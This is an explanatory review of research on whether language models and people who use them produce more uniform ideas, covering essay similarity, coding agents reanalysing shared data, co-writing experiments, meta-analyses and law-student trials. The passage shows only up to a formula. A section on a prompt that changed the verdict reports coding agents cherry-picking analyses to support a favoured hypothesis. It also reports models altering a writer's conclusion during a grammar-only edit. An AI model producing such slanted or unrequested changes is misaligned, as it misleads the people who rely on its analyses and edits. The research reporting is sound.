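The main experiment in *Artificial Hivemind* tested whether models from different developers give similar answers. Each of 25 models answered 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times per request. A model's repeated answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers also shared exact wording. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

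Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures lack a suitable baseline. The original study compared them with pairs of answers to different requests, whose similarity is only about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. In the original study's own data, pairs of answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level the original study treated as convergence.

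Some convergence remains after this correction. With a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2 per cent of same-model pairs in the original study scored above 0.8, two to three times the share for pairs with different ideas. Most answers also used the same metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2 per cent of the 2,150 answers they examined from the original study and in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers from 15 newer models.

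People might favour the river too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers but did not use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found a human baseline in OpenAssistant, a collection of chat messages written by volunteers. They compared about three people's answers to each of 390 prompts, across 13 languages, with answers from 23 open models. The average similarity was:

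- 0.657 between different people;
- 0.750 between different models;
- 0.857 between repeated answers from the same model.

Different models were more alike than different people in all of the 13 languages except Basque. No editor had picked these volunteers for their opposing views, so the result supports Kim and colleagues' finding without the main weakness of their baseline.

It is hard to tell how many lost ideas the gap represents. An average of 0.750 is only slightly above the typical similarity that Schaeffer and colleagues measured between answers with different ideas. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the people's. Shortening every answer to 500 characters barely changed the comparison between one model and different people, but Davey and colleagues do not report that check for different models.

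### The variety of factual claims

Arguments also depend on the facts writers know. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics. They split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, grouped claims that entail each other, and calculated the effective number of claims.

Among the models, GPT-5 had the most varied claims, with an average effective number of 2,621 per topic. The top web pages from a Google search, up to 40 per topic, had 3,110, or 18.7 per cent more. The researchers consider this gap a minimum because their correction for sample size tends to understate the variety of search results.

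Newer models generally produced more varied claims than their predecessors, except in the Qwen family, so training does not necessarily make each generation narrower. Giving a model retrieved web pages raised its effective number by about 657, from an average of 940. Topics about the United States gained more than those about many other countries, probably because the search ran from the US.

Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize more and so give a narrower set of answers. Smaller models may instead appear more varied because they make more mistakes, since the method counts false claims as well as true ones. The web comparison gives lawyers and analysts a reason to look beyond a model's answers for evidence, but it doesn't show how many of the additional claims are accurate or relevant.

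### Research teams and coding agents

Coding agents, which are models that write and run programs on their own, look much less uniform when they analyse data. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, reused an earlier study in which 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each and compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams. In each run, the agent designed the study, wrote the code and drew a conclusion, with no memory of the other runs.

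The human teams produced 342 statistical models, Codex 359 and Claude Code 1,058. In all three groups, most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. No model from either agent matched a human team's model on all 174 coded decisions, such as which countries and controls to include.

One run can produce dozens of slight variations on a statistical model, so a large number of models doesn't guarantee variety. On a scale where 1 means identical decisions, the typical overlap between two models was 0.70 for Codex and about 0.45 for both Claude Code and the human teams. Codex produced about as many models as the human teams, but its methods were more uniform. Claude Code's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and it produced about three times as many models as they did.

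Both agents varied less than the human teams in which countries they included, a choice that had caused much of the disagreement between the original teams. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with 10 per cent of Claude Code runs and 5 per cent of Codex runs.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, found a similar mixture of disagreement and narrowness in finance. They had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for a US stock-market fund. The agents disagreed because of the same kinds of choices that had divided human teams in an earlier study, but they did not try some of the approaches those teams used. For trading volume, the choice between counting dollars and counting shares explained 95 per cent of the variance in the agents' estimates.

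Fixed lists of analytic choices can miss some of the variety among analyses. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an experiment by Bertran and colleagues in which AI agents' conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams. About a third of the 1,120 items recovered from the agents' analyses did not fit such a list, and one unlisted decision changed the conclusion.

### An instruction that changed the verdict

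Alizadeh and colleagues also tested how easily a prompt could influence the agents. Telling an agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy changed some of its methods but not its average estimates. They then told each agent to explore defensible approaches and choose the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 of 20 runs to 18 of 20, but its average share of significant negative estimates rose only from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent, a change within the margin of error. Codex's supporting verdicts rose from 3 to 5.

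The researchers attribute Claude Code's change mainly to missing decision rules. Under the new instruction, 12 of its 20 plans did not state what evidence would count as support, and 10 of those runs reached a supporting verdict. But all 8 runs that did state a rule also reached a supporting verdict, compared with none of the 11 that stated one under the ordinary prompt, so missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Some of the stated rules were also looser.

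The experiment shows that varied methods don't prevent uniform conclusions. An institution that checked only the methods would have seen a wide range, even though nearly every run reached the conclusion favoured in the prompt. The experiment doesn't show that agents are more biased than people, because Claude Code was instructed to be selective and the human teams weren't.

### Why essays and analyses give different results

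An essay has one main argument, while a data analysis combines many choices. Suppose a model choosing between two options picks the same one 80 per cent of the time. Two of its essays would make the same main argument 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two analyses with ten such choices, each made independently, would match on all ten only about 2 per cent of the time (0.68¹⁰). A model can therefore produce many different analyses even if each choice is as predictable as an essay's main argument.

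An analysis's verdict is the closest counterpart to a main argument, and verdicts varied little among people or agents. Under the ordinary prompt, 18 of 20 Claude Code runs and 17 of 20 Codex runs did not support the immigration hypothesis. Of the 72 human teams, 8 declared support. There was less variety for the models to narrow here than in the opinion essays because the human verdicts were already fairly uniform.

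The human groups also worked under different conditions. The research teams all used the same data, which limited what they could reasonably conclude, while the essayists could choose their own evidence and had been invited to contribute to a debate.

A legal brief resembles both tasks. It defends one interpretation of a rule, as an essay defends a claim, but its writer also makes many choices about precedents, facts and the order of the argument. Models might therefore produce briefs that differ in detail but defend the same interpretation, though neither study tested this.

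### Asking for variety, assigning roles and using several models

Users can recover some range without retraining a model by asking for several answers in one response. Yao found that an instruction to consider diverse perspectives made almost no difference when the model wrote each answer in a separate call. Raising the temperature also did little. Kim and colleagues got much more variety by requesting all the essays in one response, which lets a model make each essay different from those it has already written. The two studies differ in other ways, but the contrast fits what *Verbalized Sampling* found for jokes, that most of the gain in variety came from asking for several at once.

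Rewording a request may change the text more than the ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts for metaphors, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling images. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. With the poet prompt, however, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, and the increase was not statistically significant.

Assigning a model different roles widens its range of opinions more than general instructions do. In tests of seven models on 100 contested questions, Yao gave each call a different occupation, such as elementary school teacher, in a single sentence. This increased the spread of opinions about 2.5 times as much as the best of the simple alternatives. Adding age, race and location didn't consistently increase the spread further and sometimes reduced it. Follow-up questions to one persona produced largely different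 opinions from group discussions among several, so combining the two formats covered more opinions than either alone. The study had no human comparison, so it can't show how much of the human range the roles restored.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) compares metaphors written by models with those written by people. Dong and Yakura built personas from the age, education, first language and other details of their experiment's participants, then had three models complete the same tasks using these personas. The best model reached 75.3 per cent of the diversity of people writing without AI. Writing in the personas' native languages and raising the temperature both increased diversity, but neither raised it to the human level. One model became more varied at a very high temperature, but 14.3 per cent of its words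 were gibberish. Surprise is more valuable in metaphors than in legal arguments, so the percentage may not apply to the latter, but the result is a reason not to substitute a panel of personas for a panel of people.

Using several models helps more than asking one model again, as the similarity scores of Davey and colleagues indicate. In the Times debates, all five models were asked for variety, and pooling their essays raised recovery of the human writers' main arguments from about half to 73.9 per cent. In the Boston Review forums, the pooled essays recovered 63.1 per cent.

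The models tended to miss the same arguments. On average, 2.45 of the five models found a given human argument. If they had missed arguments independently, their pooled essays would have recovered about 97 per cent of the human arguments. The pool found 98.1 per cent of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8 per cent of those made by one person. The pool also contained five times as many essays as one model's set, and Kim and colleagues do not report whether a single model would do as well with that many.

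Buying several products is therefore a good way for an institution to recover common arguments, but a less reliable way to find the rare reading that only one specialist would raise. An office may also lose much of the variety it gained by using several agents if it gives them all the same exemplary brief. The spread of estimates from Gao and Xiao's agents hardly changed when the agents received written reviews from other agents, but it fell sharply when they read the five top-rated reports, largely because they copied the reports' methods.

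## Experiments on people who write or brainstorm with a model

People who write with a post-trained model usually produce texts that are more alike than those of people who write alone. The average difference is modest and depends heavily on how much of the model's text the writers keep. Only one of the experiments below also gave some writers a base model, so it provides the most direct evidence on whether post-training causes the similarity.

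### Alone, with a base model or with a tuned model

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers and copyeditors through the freelance marketplace Upwork. In each session, a writer produced three argumentative essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students most need to learn at school. The writer worked alone on one essay, with a base model (OpenAI's davinci) on another, and with a model tuned on human feedback (text-davinci-003, from the InstructGPT family) on the third. The order and the topics varied at random. They collected 300 essays, ten on each of ten topics in each condition.

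The models worked as autocomplete. When writers pressed the tab key, they saw five possible continuations that they could accept, edit or reject. Writers had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but did not have to use any. The software recorded every keystroke, so the researchers knew whether the writer or the model had produced each character.

Another model then summarized each essay as about seven key points, roughly its sub-arguments. The researchers measured how much these key points overlapped between essays on the same topic, and what share of them remained distinct after similar ones were grouped.

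| | Alone | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points between essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points, strict matching | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct key points, loose matching | 54.3% | 51.4% | 49.4% |
| Text supplied by the model | none | 36% | 32% |
| Similarity among the five suggestions | none | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Essays written with the tuned model were significantly more alike than those in either other group. Essays written with the base model did not differ significantly from those written without a model. Writers accepted about 70 per cent of the suggestions from each model, so heavier use of the tuned model can't explain the difference.

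To find where the similarity came from, the researchers attributed each key point to the writer or the model, depending on which had written most of the matching sentence. In a typical essay, the model supplied about 40 per cent of the key points. The tuned model's points were more alike across essays than the base model's, while the writers' own points were equally alike whichever model they used. The writers' own phrasing was also no more repetitive than when they worked alone. Padmakumar and He conclude that the loss of diversity came mainly from text the tuned model supplied, though they don't give a percentage.

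The base model may also have made essays more similar, though its effect wasn't statistically significant. Essays written with it scored 0.004 higher for similarity than those written alone, about a third of the tuned model's increase of 0.012. The remaining two thirds, roughly, may not be due to post-training alone, because OpenAI built the tuned model, text-davinci-003, on a newer base model than davinci. The tuned model's total effect was small, an 8 per cent rise in similarity.

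Both models are now very old, and most people today use chat assistants that can write a whole draft. None of the later trials in this section has a base-model arm. They compare a post-trained model with no model or, in one case, with a deck of cards, so they can't separate the effect of post-training from the effect of getting suggestions from any model.

### Stories and lists of ideas

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had participants write eight-sentence stories, either alone or with up to five three-sentence story ideas from a model, according to their later account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Evaluators found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But these stories were also more similar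 to one another. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, give the increase in similarity as 10.7 per cent for writers offered one idea and 8.9 per cent for those offered five.

Wan and Kalman suspected that the original experiment found reduced diversity partly because all its ideas came from identical prompts. They ran one of those prompts 30 times and got plots with an average similarity of 0.91. They then had a model invent ten personas, including a comedy lover from the Caribbean, and write 30 plots as each one. Plots by different personas had an average similarity of 0.83. The stories people wrote from these persona plots were, as a set, at least as diverse as stories people wrote without help.

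This result suggests that some of the convergence comes from giving everyone nearly the same input, which an institution could change without retraining a model. The evidence is weaker than a direct test because participants received either the varied plots or none, so the comparison with ordinary prompting relies on a different experiment with different people.

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, asked participants for lists of ideas instead of finished texts. The 33 people in their analysis had eight minutes for each of four tasks, such as making a stuffed toy more fun or imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak. They used ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5 at the time, for two of the tasks. For the other two they used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside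 down".

People listed about one more idea per task with ChatGPT than with the cards, and their ideas covered 27 per cent more categories. But the ideas were also closer to the group's average, at a distance of 0.24 compared with 0.28 for the cards (an effect of 0.47 standard deviations). Each person's own list was about as varied with either tool, so the narrowing appeared only between different people's ideas.

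Counting the ideas that no one else had gave a less clear result. People using ChatGPT averaged 0.74 such ideas and people using the cards averaged 0.97, a difference that chance could explain in so small a group. The cards are also meant to provoke unusual ideas, so people working without any tool might have produced less varied ideas than those using the cards. Of the 36 people recruited, 31 pasted the task into ChatGPT word for word, which fits Wan and Kalman's explanation.

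### Neutral essays and edited drafts

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an argumentative essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. Of those 55, 28 used it to write less than 40 per cent of their text, including 12 who refused to let it write any. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

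A model judged whether each essay argued for, argued against or stayed neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9 per cent more common among the heavy users than in the group without a model. The increase is relative, so if 40 in 100 people without a model wrote neutral essays, about 68 in 100 heavy users would. When the researchers mapped all the essays by meaning, the heavy users' essays also clustered tightly, while the light users' essays resembled those written without a model.

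The trial assigned access at random, but participants chose how heavily to use the model. Those with no firm opinion may have relied on it more, and they might have written neutral essays without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, although the light users would dilute any effect. Two other findings make it more likely that the model contributed. Heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group. Kim and colleagues also found that models took strong stances less often than human essayists did.

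The second part of the study avoids self-selection. It used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each came with an expert's comments and the student's revision. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes in the same direction, towards a type of essay that no student had written.

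The models did this even when the researchers asked them only to correct grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku's grammar edit removed "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. A lawyer who asked for a grammar edit might not notice that the model had removed a qualification and added a condition. However, the measured changes reflect tone as well as meaning, and a few examples don't show how often a model changes a writer's conclusion.

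*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* examined which features of essays converge under this kind of editing. A model rewrote 1,375 student essays with each of three prompts, and another model scored the structure of every version. Variance in the essays' cohesion fell by 70 to 78 per cent, but variance in how many perspectives they considered rose. Variance in the depth of argument could fall or rise depending on how specific the prompt was.

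These scores measure the form of an argument more than its content. Two essays can each weigh three perspectives and have none in common, or get different scores while drawing on the same few perspectives. The students also had no chance to reject the model's changes, so the result describes the model's effect on drafts rather than how people use a model when they write.

### Paying people to be original

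Participants in many experiments have little reason to care whether their work resembles anyone else's. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) gave some participants a reason to care. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 wrote pitches for a digital camera. In each trial, the researchers randomly gave half the participants a chat assistant running GPT-5 mini, which they had to use at least once.

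Half of each group competed for bonuses that went only to the most original entries. The other half earned a bonus if their work met a standard of technical quality, regardless of how many others did. The experiment therefore compares two reward systems that differ in both the goal and whether people competed.

The researchers compared the texts using seven embedding models, some designed to capture meaning and others style. Across both trials and both types of reward, texts written with AI were significantly more alike than texts written alone in 19 of 28 comparisons. Most people asked the assistant for at least one complete draft. The assistant's first complete drafts were on average 43 per cent more similar to one another than the texts people submitted, so people recovered much of the variety by editing and asking for changes.

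In the pitch trial, rewarding originality made the texts of people using AI more varied on six of the seven measures. In the smaller story trial, most of the differences were in the same direction, but none was significant. Even with the reward, people using AI wrote less varied texts than people writing alone in both trials. The reward also lowered technical quality somewhat, but weaker writing did not explain all of the gain in variety.

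The two groups differed most clearly in how much of the assistant's text they kept. In the pitch trial, 87 per cent of the three-word sequences in a typical participant's text came from the assistant when participants were rewarded for quality, compared with 67 per cent when they were rewarded for originality. Extra effort on prompts seemed to matter less. In the story trial, people rewarded for originality spent up to 50 per cent longer writing prompts, without a matching gain in variety.

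Stories by people who kept little of the assistant's text were generally as varied as stories written alone, while stories by people who kept a lot were more alike. People chose how much to rely on the assistant, as Abdulhai and colleagues' heavy users did, so this doesn't prove that keeping less text causes more variety. It is consistent with Padmakumar and He's finding that the similarity came from text the model supplied. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text, so practice alone may not make stories more varied.

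Jo and Raghavan also point out a statistical problem in earlier work. Every text in a group contributes to the similarity scores of all the others, so the scores are not independent and standard tests make the results look more certain than they are. Jo and Raghavan corrected for this. Padmakumar and He used a standard test for their similarity scores, but they tested their finding about distinct key points by comparing the real groups with randomly reshuffled ones.

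A client pays a lawyer for a brief that wins, whether or not it resembles other firms' briefs, so a lawyer's incentive is closer to the reward for quality. Scientists and journalists gain more than lawyers do from saying something new. If the results carry over to professional work, arguments would converge more in offices that reward only quality than in those that also reward unusual but defensible arguments.

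### One assistant or two

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second assistant preserves variety. Each participant wrote two short essays, one argumentative and one creative, with about five minutes for each. Some wrote alone, some had one assistant (either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), and others had both, each with its own role. For the argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence. The assistants mostly gave brief feedback instead of drafting text.

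The researchers used a model to extract key points from the essays and measured how similar they were across people:

| | Similarity of key points | Gain in essay quality (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.735 | none |
| One assistant | 0.748 | 0.33 |
| Two specialized assistants | 0.737 | 0.23 |

The difference between one assistant and none was statistically significant (p = 0.033), while two assistants gave almost the same result as none (p = 0.95). The difference between two assistants and one, which matters most for choosing between them, was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.065). The difference between one assistant and none would also not be significant after adjustment for three comparisons. The experiment is therefore a reason to test using two assistants further, but not yet good evidence that it works.

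The study also doesn't show why two assistants might help, since the group with two assistants received both an extra model and specialized roles. People in that group more often felt overwhelmed or confused. Of the 419 people recruited, 247 produced two usable essays, and the researchers suspect that many of the others were automated accounts. They don't report similarity separately for the argumentative essays.

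If the effect of a single assistant is real, it complicates Padmakumar and He's explanation. Their model inserted text into essays, whereas these assistants mainly commented on what people had written. So advice may be enough to make people's points more alike, even when they write most of the sentences themselves.

### How large the average effect is

Two meta-analyses found that AI makes people's work more alike, but their averages differ widely. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that AI reduced the diversity of ideas by an average of 0.86 on a standardized scale. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effects from 19 studies and described the increase in similarity as small. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average increase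 as 0.334.

Both use a standardized difference, usually written d:

$$d = \frac{\text{average with AI} - \text{average without AI}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Hedges' g, which Holzner and colleagues report, is the same quantity with a small correction for small samples. One way to interpret it is to pick one person who used AI and one who did not, and ask how often the first has the less distinctive work. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the answers are:

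| Estimate | Size of effect | Chance that the AI user's work is less distinctive |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 50% |
| De Rooij and Biskjaer | 0.334 | 59% |
| Holzner and colleagues, without one outlier | 0.656 | 68% |
| Holzner and colleagues, all effects | 0.863 | 73% |

None of these figures measures how many ideas a group lost, because the standard deviation depends on what researchers compare. Suppose AI raises the average similarity between essays from 0.30 to 0.32. If researchers first average each writer's similarity to everyone else, the scores might have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the effect size would be 1.0 standard deviations. If they instead treat each pair of the same essays as a separate score, the standard deviation might be 0.10, and the effect size would be 0.2.

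The larger estimate also relies on much less evidence. It combines six effects from four studies with 1,017 participants, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −1.33 to −0.40. Holzner and colleagues estimate that 93.7 per cent of the variation among the six results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Their figures imply that true effects vary around the average with a standard deviation of about 0.56. If so, the effect in most settings would fall between −1.95 and +0.23, and in a few AI would increase diversity. Without the outlier, the range narrows to between about −1.16 and −0.15, so AI would consistently reduce diversity, but by widely varying amounts.

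One of the four studies may not belong in the average. Its title and summary-table entry suggest that it compared stories by people with stories by 60 models, rather than comparing people working with and without AI. Model-written texts are often much more alike than texts people have edited, so including this study could inflate the average.

De Rooij and Biskjaer had nearly five times as many studies, and their method accounts for several effects coming from the same study. Their search covered work up to early 2026 and included only comparisons between people working with AI and people working alone, according to Dolan (2026) in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. De Rooij and Biskjaer found a stronger effect when people looked for ideas to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, than in more open exercises,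 such as listing uses for a paperclip. Half of Holzner and colleagues' six effects came from defined problems, on research proposals and business concepts, which may explain part of the gap.

The smaller figure is therefore the better guide to the average, though an individual office's result may not match it. Both analyses draw mostly on creative tasks. A legal question is a defined problem, which might make the effect stronger, but lawyers also work from precedents that already limit what they can argue. Experiments with consultants and law students are closer to legal work than these trials.

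### Whether the similarity outlasts the model

If people's texts become more alike only because they contain a model's sentences, the similarity should disappear when people stop using the model. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When ChatGPT is gone* with 61 university students. Each day for a week, the students listed uses for an everyday object and solved a product-design problem. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days. On the five days between, 31 students used ChatGPT and the other 30 continued without it. A month later, all of them listed uses for a sponge, again working alone.

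While the students had ChatGPT, their ideas were more novel and useful than the control group's. On the seventh day, without it, most of this advantage disappeared. The similarity lasted longer:

| Average similarity of answers | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, everyone alone | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2–6, range | 0.30–0.48 | 0.35–0.59 |
| Day 30, everyone alone | 0.33 | 0.39 |

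The two groups started with almost the same scores, so the gap on day 30 probably did not exist before the experiment. But that gap comes from one task with about 30 people in each group. Each student's answer is compared with many others, so a few students with similar lists could move the average. The similarity scores also don't show whether the students had the same ideas or only phrased their ideas in similar ways.

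De Rooij and Biskjaer likewise found signs that the effect carries over to later tasks. Dolan reports that this result comes from a small group of studies and that the researchers call it preliminary. Padmakumar and He found no influence on the points people wrote themselves, but they looked only within single sessions.

These findings are compatible if people pick up a model's habits through repeated use but not in a single session. Memory is a simpler explanation for the result on day 30. Students who had read ChatGPT's suggestions for objects such as pens and bricks for five days could have reused some of them for the sponge. That would make their answers more alike without reducing their ability to think of other answers. An equivalent test for arguments would be to take the model away and ask people an unfamiliar question, for which remembered answers would be of little use.

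## Experiments with consultants, lawyers and other professionals

Management consultants who used GPT-4 came up with better product ideas than colleagues without it, but their ideas were more alike. Three trials with law students measured how well and how fast the students worked with a model, but not the range of arguments across participants. Researchers could still measure that range from the students' memos.

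### Consultants designing a shoe

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran in 2023 with 758 of its consultants, mostly early in their careers. Of these, 385 developed a new shoe for a neglected market or sport, and the other 373 analysed a business case. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on prompting it. The shoe task had 18 parts, from listing at least ten ideas to writing a press release. Graders who did not know which consultants had used GPT-4 scored the shoe work done with it about 32 per cent higher on average.

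The researchers measured variety only on the list of ideas. They split each list into single ideas and embedded each one with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. Each consultant's score was

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|A_i|\,|B_i|}\sum_{a \in A_i}\sum_{b \in B_i} e_a \cdot e_b$$

where A_i is the consultant's own ideas, B_i is the ideas of everyone else in the same condition, and e_a · e_b is the similarity of two ideas. A higher score means that the consultant's ideas were closer, on average, to other people's. The average can miss some overlap, however. If every consultant listed the same ten unrelated ideas, only one pair in ten would match, and the score would be about 0.1 even though the lists were identical.

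Consultants with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. The researchers also gave ChatGPT the question in 100 separate sessions, and the resulting lists were the most alike of all. In BCG's report, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023) put the loss of diversity at 41 per cent and add that people barely increased diversity by editing the model's output.

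The 41 per cent figure is based on the similarity of embeddings, so it doesn't mean that 41 per cent of the ideas disappeared. If a model describes every shoe in the same format, embeddings will score even very different shoes as similar. Schaeffer and colleagues found this problem with metaphors about time. A count of the distinct markets or designs would have been easier to interpret. The variety result rests on the 2023 analysis, because the main text of the 2026 version no longer reports it.

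For the 2026 version, design students with experience in footwear rated each idea separately for creativity. They scored ideas from the GPT-4 groups 12 to 14 per cent higher, on the same question for which the consultants' ideas had become more alike.

Consultants had good reason to keep GPT-4's text, because the firm reported the top fifth of performers to their managers, and Candelon and colleagues found that answers further from GPT-4's draft tended to get lower grades. Most consultants with access to GPT-4 copied heavily, with a most common score of about 0.87 on a scale where 1 means a word-for-word copy. Jo and Raghavan likewise found that people paid for quality kept more of an assistant's text than people paid for originality.

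The business case shows why a variety score needs a check on correctness. Consultants had to say which of three brands a company should invest in, and BCG had designed the case so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. Without the model, 84.5 per cent chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 per cent with GPT-4 and 60 per cent with GPT-4 and the course. The recommendations became more varied because more of them were wrong. If all the wrong answers named the same brand, the chance that two consultants agreed fell from 74 per cent without the model to 52 per cent with the model and the course.

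### A crowd and a single prompter

In *The Crowdless Future* (2024), Boussioux, Lane and colleagues compared business ideas from a human crowd with ideas the researchers developed by prompting GPT-4. The human ideas came from a contest on the circular economy, which reuses materials instead of discarding them. The contest drew 125 entrants from many industries. The researchers then recruited 300 evaluators, who each judged 13 ideas chosen at random from the 234.

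The crowd's ideas were more novel than those developed with GPT-4, both on average and when comparing the most novel ideas from each group. One entrant in the crowd proposed interlocking bricks made of foundry dust and waste plastic. The ideas developed with GPT-4 scored higher for strategic viability, financial and environmental value, and overall quality. An earlier version of the paper, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2023), also reports that the crowd's texts differed more from one another in meaning on average, though the two groups overlapped considerably.

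The experiment compared a crowd of 125 people from different backgrounds with what MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes as a single human working with AI, so it changed the number of people as well as the tool. To isolate the model's effect, researchers would need a second crowd in which each person had a model. Novelty ratings are also an imperfect measure of variety, because an evaluator who sees 13 ideas can't tell whether one that seems new appears many times among the other 221.

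Some of the gap in novelty depended on the prompt. When the researchers told GPT-4 after each idea to address a different problem with a different solution, its ideas were rated about as novel as the crowd's and kept their advantage in quality. This fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that models write more varied essays when their context includes what they have already written.

The effect may also depend on when people use a model. The same magazine article describes an experiment in which AI reduced the variety of cartoon captions when it helped generate them, but not when it only helped people choose among captions they had written. Lawyers could apply this by listing their own arguments before they consult a model, although choosing a caption is much simpler than choosing a legal argument.

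### What the legal trials measured

In the first of the three trials, held in 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz had 60 students at the University of Minnesota draft a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo, each with or without GPT-4 (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The researchers timed the work, graded it without knowing who had used the model, and surveyed the students. Access to GPT-4 changed the average grade by between −0.07 and +0.24 points on a four-point scale, depending on the task, and cut the time by 12 to 32 per cent.

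Later tools improved quality more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, a legal assistant that retrieves sources. The trial had 127 participants, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Its registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), lists the outcomes. Law professors graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism, and the researchers measured productivity as the average grade divided by the minutes spent. Both tools raised quality, and productivity rose by 50 to 130 per cent in five of the six tasks.

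The third trial asked whether using a model weakens a student's own reasoning. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz recruited about 100 upper-level law students, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, a university article on the work. All of them worked on one problem, about restrictions that bind later owners of personal property. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning*, a post by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes four steps:

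1. The students summarized the law from five sources. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other used no AI.
2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources.
3. Everyone wrote a memo applying the law to a client's case, without AI but with their own summary to hand.
4. Everyone revised that memo with Gemini.

The students who used Gemini for the first step wrote summaries that were 50 to 70 per cent better. They also wrote better memos in the third step, when nobody had AI, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In the final step, weak memos often improved and some strong ones got worse.

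### How the memos could show a loss of arguments

Graders score each memo separately, so the average grade doesn't show whether the memos repeat one another. Researchers could pool all the memos on one task, have lawyers code the arguments in each without knowing who had used AI, and compare the range of arguments in each group. The third trial's client memo suits this method well because it asked students to recommend arguments and rebut counterarguments, whereas a contract or handbook section calls for less argument.

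The reference set should include arguments from every group. If it came only from students without AI, that group would automatically cover all of it. Specialists should add any missing arguments and remove those that no competent lawyer could defend.

Suppose the coders find eight defensible arguments in 40 unaided memos and 80 memos written with one of two tools. In this invented example, the numbers of memos that make each argument are:

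| | Without a model (40 memos) | With a model (80 memos) |
|---|---|---|
| Argument 1 | 32 | 80 |
| Argument 2 | 28 | 76 |
| Argument 3 | 20 | 72 |
| Argument 4 | 12 | 60 |
| Argument 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Argument 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Argument 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Argument 8 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average arguments per memo** | **2.6** | **3.7** |
| **Coverage, all memos** | **1.00** | **0.88** |
| **Coverage, samples of 20** | **0.93** | **0.67** |

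The last row comes from a formula for the expected coverage of a random sample of m memos from a group of n:

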